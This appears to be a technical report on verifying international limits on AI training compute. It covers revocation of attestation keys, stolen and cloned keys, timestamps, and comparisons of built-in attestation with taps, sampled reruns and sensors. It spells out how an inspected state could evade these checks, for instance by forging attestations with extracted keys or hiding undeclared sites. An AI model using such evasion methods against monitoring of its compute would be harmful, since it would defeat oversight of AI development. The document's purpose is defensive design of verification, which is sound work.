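1. Sensors measure small electrical differences that arose when the factory made the enclosure.
2. A circuit calculates a key from these measurements and uses it to decrypt the chip's secrets.
3. While the power is on, the sensors watch for an intrusion and delete the secrets if they detect one.
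4. If someone opens the enclosure while the power is off, the measurements change and the circuit can no longer calculate the key.

Some commercial security modules already delete their keys when they detect tampering. But much of the research on such protections concerns small, low-power devices. AI chips draw hundreds of watts, so their enclosures have to let heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues write that nobody has extensively tested existing protections on the kinds of chips used to train AI.

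False alarms and repairs would also take up a lot of inspectors' time. If each of the 1,250 enclosures wrongly erased its keys once in ten years, the site would lose a host about every three days. Technicians would have to open an enclosure to replace a failed GPU. Inspectors would probably have to work at the site permanently. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country have accompanied inspectors for decades, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same arrangement.

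Cameras could record who opens a host, and Baker and colleagues suggest tamper-evident ones. A camera can't see inside a processor, and the inspected party may fear that it will reveal other secrets. Its recordings also need a signature to show that they are genuine, so the camera needs a secret key of its own in the same building. Both states can examine a camera more easily than an AI chip, and they could choose one that neither state's companies made. (Separate devices that monitor the computing itself raise further questions.)

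None of these measures covers the years before inspectors arrived. The 2025 extraction involved server processors, so the two states could start by replacing those instead of the GPUs. The site has 1,250 hosts, most of which would need one or two new processors. Inspectors could follow the new processors from the factory, watch technicians install them, and seal the hosts the same day. Any keys the inspected party had taken from the old processors would then not be on the list.

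## Revoking attestation keys and judging old records

New processors and sealed hosts make an attestation key harder to steal, but the inspecting party still needs a procedure for when it discovers a theft. Revocation means declaring that verifiers must no longer accept a key, a certificate or a software version. Chip makers already do this for commercial customers, who mostly want to know whether a server is safe to use today. The inspecting party also has to decide what to do with months of workload records that depend on the revoked key.

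### Four ways to withdraw trust

"Revocation" can refer to four acts with very different effects. At the site with 10,000 GPUs, they would work out as follows.

| Act | Machines affected | Can an update restore them? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking one chip's certificate | One GPU, or one processor and the eight GPUs in its host | Usually not; the operator has to replace the chip |
| Revoking an issuing authority, whose key signs many chips' certificates | Every chip it has certified, perhaps all 10,000 and many more elsewhere | Not with firmware, but the maker can issue new certificates if the chips' own keys are still secret |
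| Refusing outdated firmware | Every machine below the minimum version | Yes, once a fixed version exists |
| Withdrawing a reference value | Every machine running that release | Yes, by installing another approved release |

Suppose a GPU's firmware exists in versions 10, 11 and 12, and reviewers find malicious code in version 12. The states would have to withdraw the reference value for version 12 alone, because raising the minimum version would exclude the two sound versions before it excluded version 12. They can do this on their own lists without waiting for the maker.

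### NVIDIA's status service

NVIDIA runs an online service that reports the revocation status of its certificates through a standard protocol, OCSP. According to NVIDIA's *Releases*, the service opened in July 2023 for the H100 and for the certificates on its driver and firmware reference values. NVIDIA added its NVSwitch chips in August 2024.

A verifier sends the certificate's identifier, and the service returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The sample answer in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* is valid for 24 hours, so a verifier that reuses it could accept a key for up to a day after revocation. The verifier can include a nonce to get a new answer. NVIDIA's sample command omits the nonce and skips the check on the answer's signature. That is harmless in a demonstration, but an inspecting party that copied the command could accept a forged "good".

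If NVIDIA has revoked a certificate in the GPU's own certificate chain, NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that the user stop using the device or software and replace it. If NVIDIA has revoked the certificate for a driver or firmware release, the user has to switch to another release. That could be difficult if the revoked release is the newest firmware, because users cannot always go back to an older version.

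NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, a revocation that it may later lift. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* shows that the verification software then gives a warning. The software also reports the reason for a revocation, but its output has no field for the date when a key became unsafe, which an inspecting party would need to judge old records.

### Intel's lists and grace periods

Intel handles stolen keys and flawed firmware separately. For stolen keys, it publishes revocation lists, which are signed files naming the certificates that verifiers should reject. In late October 2025, researchers made public the TEE.fail attack, for which they had built a bot that signed false attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its lists to stop the bot and asked everyone who runs a verifier to download them again after November 9, so the response took about two weeks. The researchers had also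 distributed a sample verification tool with an older copy of the list, which kept accepting the forgeries.

For flawed firmware, Intel uses a process called trusted computing base recovery.

1. Intel announces the flaw and the fix. It also publishes new data that verifiers can use to recognize unpatched machines, and issues new certificates for the platforms.
2. Operators install the fix. Depending on the flaw, this may mean new microcode, a new BIOS (the server's startup firmware) or a new TDX module.
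3. Verifiers that request the "early" data stop treating unpatched machines as up to date.
4. Twelve months later, the same data becomes the "standard" set, which verifiers receive if they do not specify a preference.

The dates below come from Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* and, for recovery 18, from an older Intel edition of the same page.

| Recovery | Early data | Standard data |
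|---|---|---|
| 18 | November 12, 2024 | November 12, 2025 |
| 19 | May 13, 2025 | May 13, 2026 |
| 20 | August 12, 2025 | August 12, 2026 |
| 21 (TDX only) | February 10, 2026 | February 10, 2027 |

In late November 2026, a verifier that used the default would therefore still accept processors without the February fixes. The delay used to be much shorter. Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, writes that old and new data once overlapped by at most six weeks. The overlap grew to six months for the recovery of March 2024 and to twelve months in November 2024. Fortanix objected that a cloud provider could put off security updates for a year without customers being able to tell.

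Intel defends grace periods by arguing that an immediate change could deny service to a large share of a company's users. That argument is weaker for a single site with an agreed update schedule. An inspecting party could request the early data and apply its own deadlines, such as the seven days in the sample policy. It can also request the data for a numbered recovery between the early and standard ones, as Intel forum moderator Scott_R_Intel explained in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*.

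The disruption to the log depends on the fix. For recovery 21, the operator can replace the TDX module while VMs keep running, if the hypervisor supports this. Otherwise the host has to restart, and every VM on it needs a new logging key. Some earlier fixes required a BIOS update.

It is unclear whether a processor can be trusted again after its key is stolen. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK key?*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked how to restore trust in a processor whose certified key had leaked, and whether a physical audit followed by sealing would be enough. The thread shows no reply. Even if Intel certified a new key for the processor, an operator who still had the equipment could try to extract that one too.

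### Version-dependent, anonymous and shared keys

AMD's signing key changes with the firmware version, so a verifier that requires a newer version rejects a key stolen under an older one. This protection fails if the thief has the chip's underlying secret or can repeat the attack. AMD also publishes revocation lists for its processor families. The inspecting party should confirm with AMD that a list can name a single chip, not just the authority that certified the whole family.

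Intel's first attestation scheme for SGX, EPID, made revocation harder because it hid which chip had signed. Anati (2016), in *SGX TCB Recovery*, described it as remote anonymous attestation. Each chip belonged to a large group, and a verifier learned only that some member had produced the signature. EPID therefore needed three kinds of revocation list.

- Leaked keys. Verifiers could test whether one of these keys had produced a signature.
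- Suspect signatures. Every chip that signed afterward had to prove, without identifying itself, that it had not produced any signature on the list. The work grew with the length of the list.
- Whole groups. This excluded every chip in the group, including the honest ones.

Anonymous attestation with one fixed pseudonym per chip would avoid most of this difficulty, because the inspecting party could reject a chip's pseudonym.

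Google publishes a list of revoked and suspended attestation certificates for Android phones, with reasons such as a leaked key or a software flaw. Phone makers long installed the same key in large batches of phones so that apps could not use it to track one owner, which meant that revoking a leaked key affected the whole batch. Newer phones get short-lived certificates from Google's servers, so a stolen key soon becomes useless if Google refuses to renew its certificate. Under an agreement, though, a maker could stop a site from producing valid attestations by not renewing the site's certificates.

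### When the status service does not answer

Web browsers have often accepted a certificate when the revocation status service did not respond, so an attacker could defeat revocation by blocking the query. NVIDIA's software instead retries the query, then aborts the verification and returns an error, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. The inspecting party should not treat that error as a violation, any more than it would a broken network connection.

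Unlike a browser, the inspecting party doesn't have to decide immediately whether to believe a record, so it could follow these steps.

1. Send status queries from its own premises, where the inspected party can't block them.
2. Reuse the last signed answer until it expires.
3. After that, continue to challenge the chips and store their reports, but mark the records as provisional. It can check a certificate later, but it can't go back and send yesterday's nonce.
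4. When the service returns, query every certificate again and settle the provisional records.
5. If the service stays down for 14 days, decide jointly with the inspected party, using saved certificates and their own revocation lists.

An answer of "unknown" needs separate treatment, because the service is working but does not recognize the certificate. The cause might be a database error, or the maker may never have issued the certificate. The inspecting party should hold those records until the maker explains the cause.

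The number of queries is manageable. Checking all five certificates in each GPU's chain would take up to 50,000 queries per round, or 7.2 million a day if the verifier repeated them every ten minutes. If each answer is valid for 24 hours, one round a day is enough.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that stores status answers and reference values on the customer's premises and can serve networks cut off from the internet. The inspecting party should run this cache itself, since an operator could keep an outdated one. A stored answer can't contain a new nonce, so the verifier has to rely on the answer's expiry time. Access to Trust Outpost requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

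### Who may revoke

NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so the US government could discredit genuine records from a Chinese site by ordering the companies to revoke certificates. If an American site had extracted a key from one of its own chips, the maker could decline to revoke that key or wait for months, which would be harder to detect than a wrongful revocation.

A maker's ordinary business decisions can have similar effects. Once a processor's servicing lifetime ends, Intel stops assessing it for flaws, and after the next recovery the processor can no longer get a positive result from the newest data. Before that point, Intel may offer extended servicing for a fee. NVIDIA announced that its attestation services would require a key from an NVIDIA account from August 15, 2025. Makers also make mistakes. Scott_R_Intel acknowledged in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update*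 that an oversight had caused Intel's service to demand a BIOS update from some machines when a simpler update should have been enough.

No procedure can force the inspecting party to trust a key. Intel notes that anyone can verify a TDX quote and choose which checks to perform. The agreement can only specify the consequences when the inspecting party stops trusting a key, such as whether the GPU time recorded under that key counts as unaccounted for.

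| Who decides | Likely speed | Who could silence honest evidence | Who could protect a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | Days to weeks | The maker or its government | The maker or its government |
| Both states jointly | As slow as the more reluctant state | Neither state alone | Either state |
| The inspecting party alone | Hours | The inspecting party | Nobody |

A combination seems better than any of the three alone. The inspecting party could suspend a key immediately, which would put its records on hold without declaring a violation. A joint panel would then have perhaps 14 days to confirm or lift the suspension, and would consider a revocation by the maker as evidence without being bound by it. If the panel could not agree, the key would stay suspended and inspectors would visit the host.

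Suspending a key before revoking it also leaves time to find innocent causes of a failed attestation. NVIDIA warned that some drivers could make Hopper GPUs fail attestation after a legitimate repair to their memory channels, which a newer driver fixed. Revoking a GPU's key after its first failure would have discarded healthy hardware.

Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action when a verification mechanism can also be used for enforcement. Revoking a GPU's certificate becomes enforcement if the site's software then refuses to use that GPU. The logging VM should instead keep running and report the revoked status abroad, so that a disputed revocation affects only the evidence.

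### A key stolen between two inspections

Suppose the inspected party sends server 12's log head abroad at the end of every day. Inspectors examine the host at the end of day 60 and find its seals intact. On day 100, someone extracts the processor's attestation key. Inspectors discover a broken seal on day 160, and the inspecting party revokes the key on day 162.

From day 100, whoever holds the stolen key can produce false records but cannot change the log heads already stored abroad. How many records can still be trusted therefore depends on whether anyone can establish when the key was stolen.

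| Records for | Date of theft known | Date of theft unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 60 | Survive | Survive |
| Days 61 to 99 | Survive | In doubt |
| Days 100 to 162 | In doubt | In doubt |
| Total in doubt | 63 days, 12,096 GPU-hours | 102 days, 19,584 GPU-hours |

Both totals are well below the sample policy's annual limit of 140,000 GPU-hours. With 13 compromised hosts, they would be about 157,000 and 255,000 GPU-hours. The larger figure is 92 percent of the GPU-hours needed to reach MIRI's strict threshold at peak speed.

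Without the daily deposits, older records would be at risk too. An attacker who can read protected memory may also get the current logging key, and could then rewrite every entry signed with it. If the VM last restarted on day 40, the records for days 40 to 99 would be in doubt even if the date of the theft were known. The clean inspection on day 60 would not make the earlier records trustworthy, because the attacker could rewrite them after the inspection.

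The two states will probably disagree about the date when the key became unsafe. The standard format for revocation lists has an optional field for that date, but somebody has to supply it. An inspected party that stole its own key would claim the latest believable date, and its rival has a reason to choose an early one. A fair default would be to start the period of doubt after the last independent evidence that the key was safe, which here is the inspection on day 60. The inspected party could shorten that period by accepting more inspections. A clean inspection on day 90 would have reduced it from 102 days to 72.

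Records in doubt may still be true. The inspecting party could count the GPU time they cover as unaccounted for until other evidence, such as a rerun of the declared jobs, supports the records.

Newly discovered firmware flaws create the same uncertainty across many more machines. A state might have found the flaws that Intel fixed in February 2026 before Intel announced them. If every such announcement canceled the older records, few would stay valid for a year. The agreement could keep older records valid unless there are signs that someone used the flaw, and could allow extra reruns for the affected period.

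### Signs of a cloned key

Discovery took 60 days in the example, and it could easily take longer. Intel could identify the key behind the TEE.fail bot because the researchers let the bot sign attestations for outsiders, whereas a state that had extracted a key from its own processor would keep its use secret.

If the real chip and the copy both answer challenges, the verifier may see the same identity with two different launch measurements, or with a firmware version that goes up and then down again. An inspected party that controls both can avoid this by letting only the copy answer, but it then has to keep the false reports consistent with everything else known about the host. A report that arrives while the host is supposedly off for repair would expose the copy, as would one that still shows the old firmware after an announced update.

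Inspectors could test for a copied key by disconnecting a host without warning while the verifier abroad continues to challenge it. If the verifier still receives fresh nonces signed with the host's key, someone has copied the key. A lack of response would be weaker evidence that no copy exists, because the operator can switch off a copy as soon as inspectors reach the building.

### Timestamps and expired certificates

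To show that a chip signed its report before a certain date, the inspecting party needs a trusted timestamp, in which an outside service signs a hash of the report together with the time it received the hash. A nonce isn't enough, because someone who has stolen the chip's key can put an old nonce in a new report. Someone who stole a key on day 100 could write a report that appears to date from day 30, but could not get a timestamp from that day.

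The inspecting party knows when each log head arrived, but an arbitrator has no reason to take its word. Both states could sign a receipt for every head, or deposit the heads with an international body. They could also publish the heads in newspapers, as the timestamping company Surety began doing with its own hashes in the 1990s.

Timestamps also help when certificates expire. The certificate for the key that signed NVIDIA's sample status answer expired on October 31, 2026. A verifier that checked the answer today could reject it for that reason alone, although the answer was valid when NVIDIA issued it. A timestamp from September 2024 would show that the answer was signed before the certificate expired.

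For each attestation report, the inspecting party should store the nonce, the full certificate chain, the revocation status response, the reference values and the acceptance policy in force that day, all under one timestamp. It can't count on the manufacturer still providing this material ten years later.

### Signatures that quantum computers cannot forge

NVIDIA's status answers and Intel's attestation both use ECDSA, a common signature method. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an ECDSA private key from its public key. Nobody is known to have built such a machine, but the records may be needed to settle disputes decades from now. By then, either state might be able to forge a report from 2026, and the inspecting party could use one to accuse its rival.

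Quantum computers threaten hash functions much less than ECDSA signatures, so a securely held log head would still commit the inspected party to its old entries. To protect the stored attestation reports and certificates, the two states can hash them together with the latest log head and add a quantum-safe signature before ECDSA becomes unsafe. One new signature covers everything up to that day. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST approved two general-purpose methods for such signatures, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA.

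Signing site heads with ML-DSA would not require new chips, because ordinary software can produce the signatures. A medium-strength ML-DSA signature takes 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 for the version of ECDSA in NVIDIA's sample. Signing a site head every ten minutes would add about 174 MB a year. Signing all 1.62 million daily reports from the site's processors and GPUs this way would add about 5.4 GB a day and would require chips that support ML-DSA.

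### The cost of replacing chips

When an update cannot restore trust, somebody has to buy new hardware. Revoking one processor's key idles eight GPUs, worth $240,000 at $30,000 each, until technicians install a new processor. If every GPU at the site had an irreparable flaw, replacing them would cost $300 million.

Baker and colleagues' figure of $120 billion for replacing 4 million H100s leaves out installation and the computing time lost while operators wait for new chips. It also assumes the replacements do not share the flaw.

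Costs on this scale would give chipmakers and both states a strong reason to play down a serious flaw. An agreement could reduce that pressure by deciding in advance who pays and by letting operators phase out flawed chips. Spread over four years, the cost would be $30 billion a year. During the phase-out, the chips' reports would be weaker evidence, and the inspecting party would need more evidence from other sources. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could fit external monitoring devices to some insecure chips instead of replacing them.

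## Built-in attestation compared with other ways of checking AI workloads

External monitors can back up attestation or replace it, and researchers disagree about which should supply the main evidence. Supporters of built-in features emphasize that they can identify the exact software and are already on the market. Skeptics doubt that a state should rely on a complex chip that stays in a rival's building.

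### Six layers of evidence

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification and argue that any one of them, if states built it fully, could verify an agreement on its own.

| Layer | Evidence it supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | Signed records of software and jobs | Untrusted makers, and flaws that may be impossible to repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data that chips or servers exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
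| Analog sensors | Power, heat and electromagnetic readings, combined with reruns of declared jobs | Needs separate trusted computers and good estimates of normal power use |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inconsistent accounts | Staff may lie without being detected |
| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted signals and hacking | Other countries can't easily check the evidence |

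The first layer, built-in attestation, gives the most direct view of a workload, because software on the machine can hash the model's weights and save the script. A tap shows only the data passing along a cable, and a power meter shows only electricity use, so inspectors have to infer what the chip computed. Baker and colleagues nevertheless consider the security problems of built-in attestation uniquely severe, because the same chip runs the workload and attests to it. Making the evidence more secure may require a manufacturer to delay or redesign an entire AI chip, whereas a separate monitoring device can be slow and simple, and another company can build it.

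They suggest that states could start with methods that are closer to ready and rely on built-in features later. The three layers based on people need relatively little preparation. Operators could probably evade both kinds of technical layer until researchers make substantial progress.

The layers are only partly independent. Attestation, taps and sensors all depend on seals and cameras in the same building, so a team that can open a host unnoticed may be able to defeat several layers at once. Whistleblowers are a more independent check, because any engineer who helps with the break-in could report it.

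More layers also help only if they cover the weakest point. Baker and colleagues note that a cheating state will choose the kind of violation least likely to be detected. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of detecting false records at a declared site but only a 40 percent chance of finding a hidden one, raising the chance of detecting false records to 99 percent does little good.

### The case for commercial hardware

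Gloria Z makes the strongest case for building on the chips companies already buy. She thinks most of these chips' security problems are hard but have known solutions, such as years of attacks by outside testers, reproducible software and open chip designs. AI systems that are good at finding vulnerabilities make attacks easier, but she expects them to speed up repairs too. She observes that security components shared by parties who distrust each other tend to become public goods, as encryption methods and the Linux kernel did, and she expects hardware to do the same.

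She also argues that if governments can check AI use only by reading what people type, safety rules could become an excuse for mass surveillance. Attested safety filters would avoid that. Zero-knowledge proofs could also show which model produced an answer, but they slow inference by several orders of magnitude.

She concedes that there is no settled way to show that the records are complete or to establish trust in the companies that certify the keys. She also admits that companies gain little from protecting their products against a hostile state. Commercial demand may therefore lead to better attestation software but do little to address physical attacks, the most important weakness under an agreement.

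### Hardware built for verification

Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computation today but could do so after five years of serious effort. They reach this verdict under deliberately pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers can train large models across many small data centers with little loss of efficiency.
- Better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
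- Militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work.
- A future treaty has to cover even that work in detail.

The proposed combination of purpose-built verification hardware and a separate data center checked by both sides suits an agreement between rivals. The hardware at thousands of hosts can stay simple, and engineers can concentrate on securing the one complicated site, the data center, which would run the computations that have to stay private. However, five years is a long time for states worried about AI research that is already speeding up.

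In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a third design, the flexHEG, which does more of the checking beside each chip. It combines a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor.

1. The enclosure holds one or more AI chips, their memory and a guarantee processor.
2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside. It can read all the data and instructions going in and out, and part of the chip's internal state.
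3. It encrypts and signs what leaves the enclosure. Several guarantee processors can combine their records into one claim, for example that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations to train.
4. If someone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing keys. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.

The design would be open source, so engineers from both states could examine it. Petrie and colleagues would also let the guarantee processor enforce rules set by its owner or a group of states. For example, the processor might stop the chip unless the operator installed a firmware update every three months. The states could shorten that deadline, and probably would have to, because if the rules in the firmware failed, a diverted group of 1,000 GPUs could reach MIRI's strict threshold in 12 days at peak speed.

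Unlike built-in attestation, the flexHEG places trust in a smaller, purpose-built processor rather than in the AI chip's maker. It still relies on a secret key inside a box that the inspected party holds. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security.

### Sampling without a jointly trusted chip

The most skeptical approach avoids complex chips that both states have to trust. It combines network taps with random checks, as follows.

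1. Capture. Simple, non-programmable taps copy all the traffic entering and leaving a group of perhaps a few hundred GPUs.
2. Commitment. The taps hash the traffic and send the signed hashes abroad. The inspected party keeps the traffic itself.
3. Challenge. Later, the inspecting party picks some hashes at random and asks for the traffic behind them.
4. Check. The inspected party loads that traffic into a sealed evaluation area at its own site. Each state has its own computers there, which rerun the work and test it against the rules.
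5. Disclosure. The two sets of computers compare their results, and only a short agreed answer, such as "compliant", leaves the area.

Each state has to trust only its own computers. The parts both states rely on are passive, such as fiber-optic splitters that duplicate a light signal, and inspectors can confirm that these contain no logic. The inspected party receives a copy of everything a tap sends and can recalculate the hashes to check whether the tap is leaking anything else.

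Rerunning a workload to check it requires powerful AI chips, and perhaps neither state will fully trust them. The inspecting party can give such a chip the inputs but withhold the output that the inspected party claimed. A compromised chip then can't fake a match, because it doesn't have the claimed output to copy.

This level of suspicion is reasonable. Researchers have built malicious circuits by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which adds no components and is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

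Random checks work well against a state that can't afford to be caught even once. If a share *p* of the records is false and each check exposes a false record, the chance of finding at least one in *n* checks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Checks | 1% of records false | 0.1% of records false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 3,000 | almost 100% | 95% |

These chances hardly depend on the total number of records, so a larger site does not need more checks. An inspected party that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would have a 74 percent chance of going undetected through one day of 300 checks, but only a 5 percent chance over ten such days. A lower chance of detection may be enough to deter cheating. If a state would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it could gain by cheating, a 5 percent chance of being caught cancels the expected gain.

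This reasoning depends on a hash mismatch being clear evidence of cheating. Random hardware errors can also cause mismatches, and if the inspected party can blame every mismatch on a malfunction, being caught once has no consequences for it. The two states would have to test the system long enough to learn how often honest errors occur. They would also have to ensure that reruns reproduce the original results exactly. AI calculations can give slightly different results when a chip adds numbers in a different order, so the operator would have to record details such as how many requests the chip processed together.

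Sampling also covers only traffic that passes a tap, so an operator could try to evade it by sending data out by radio or through the power lines. Monitoring training across many groups of GPUs would need either a much larger monitored area or taps fast enough for the links between groups. The approach still requires guards, cameras and a reliable count of the chips. The complete system exists only as a design.

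### Ratings that newer GPUs have overtaken

Two taxonomies from 2026 help compare these options. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates each of 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, requiring research and development (R&D), or speculative. A mechanism that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype.

Ansari puts the attestation of AI workloads in this third category, partly on the grounds that confidential computing on GPUs does not support jobs that use several GPUs. He cites Petrie and colleagues, writing in April 2025, for this limit. Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight B200s showed that it no longer holds within a server. AICert and Attestable Audits are also working prototypes, though small.

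A fairer rating would be at least near-term for attesting a job on one server to a commercial customer, but R&D required for attesting a large job to a rival state. Researchers have extracted keys from current server processors, and protected groups of GPUs do not yet extend across a site. Ansari already makes this distinction for remote attestation in general, rating it near-term on commercial hardware and as requiring R&D against a state.

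He also suggests that governments could adapt the performance counters in existing GPUs to measure computation. He calls this the cheapest option, but the weakest against a determined cheat. On NVIDIA's current GPUs, this method conflicts with attestation because full confidential-computing mode turns those counters off.

The table compares the four technical methods. The ratings in the readiness row are Ansari's, except for attestation, where his rating has been corrected, and network taps, which he does not rate separately.

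| | Built-in attestation | FlexHEG | Taps and sampled reruns | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspecting party must trust | The chip maker, its keys and the protection of every host | The open design, the factory and the enclosure | The taps, its own computers and the guards | The sensors, the seals and its estimate of normal readings |
| Existing chips | Recent GPUs with suitable processors | The strongest versions need new hardware | Can be added | Can be added |
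| Precision | Exact software, and job details if that software records them | Potentially all data entering or leaving the chip | All traffic at the boundary, checked by sample | Busy or idle, and perhaps training or inference |
| What the inspected party reveals | Measurements and firmware versions | Only the agreed claims | Hashes and short results | Patterns of activity |
| Readiness | Near-term for companies; requires R&D against a state | Requires R&D | Design only; proof-of-training, a related method, requires R&D | Deployable for rough readings; near-term for identifying AI work |

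The sensors' rating should give an inspecting party little reassurance. Ansari reports that software has identified AI training from power, network and chip readings with 95 percent accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to fool it. With a 5 percent error rate across the site's 1,250 hosts, inspectors would have about 60 wrong results to investigate every day.

Timing may be a reason to prefer equipment that states can add to existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that new on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely. If work began now, they would become widespread between 2032 and 2034. He expects the small group of companies that make advanced chips to lose their dominance between 2032 and 2036, after which governments would find it harder to require new features in every chip.

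*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an agreement. Seven include on-site inspectors. Only four include on-chip verification, and the same four include off-chip monitoring. The paper is mainly about how small a facility must be to escape detection. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the power used by 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s needs only the sort of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets. If that site were undeclared, evidence gathered at declared sites would not reveal it, whether or not the evidence was attested.

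### What attestation adds to the other methods

Even if taps and reruns can expose a false record when attestation has failed, attestation is still useful to the inspecting party, partly because it makes cheating harder to hide. An administrator can no longer simply alter the logging program temporarily, and stealing keys takes equipment, skilled people and access to sealed hosts.

Suppose sampled reruns have a 70 percent chance of catching false records from 13 hosts over four months. If the inspected party first has to open those hosts, inspectors also have about a 65 percent chance of finding a broken seal in that time. The combined chance is

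1 − (0.30 × 0.35) = 0.895, or about 90 percent

This assumes that the two checks fail independently. If the people who opened the hosts could also disable the taps, the real figure would be lower.

Attestation can also cover work that never crosses a tap. In the earlier example of two agent runs on server 12, Tuesday's agent trained 40 small models on eight GPUs. If the operator kept the improved training method inside the monitored group, a tap might record only the original prompt. Attested software that saved every script would have a record of the training.

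Built-in attestation contributes less to the reruns themselves. Each rerun needs a description of the job, but the operator can write it without attestation, because the rerun should reveal a false description.

Attestation may be most useful for keeping permitted work going. In the control system that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, inspectors who can't establish what the chips are doing fall back on switching off the chips, and if necessary the whole site, so a site that can show which software it runs has a better chance of staying open.

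Gloria Z also points out that an operator facing several kinds of check has to keep its false accounts consistent across all of them. The inspecting party loses that advantage if it relies on attestation and checks less. If good attestation results persuaded it to cut its sample from 3,000 records to 300, its chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 percent of its records would fall from 95 percent to 26 percent. An operator with stolen keys could produce those good results indefinitely.
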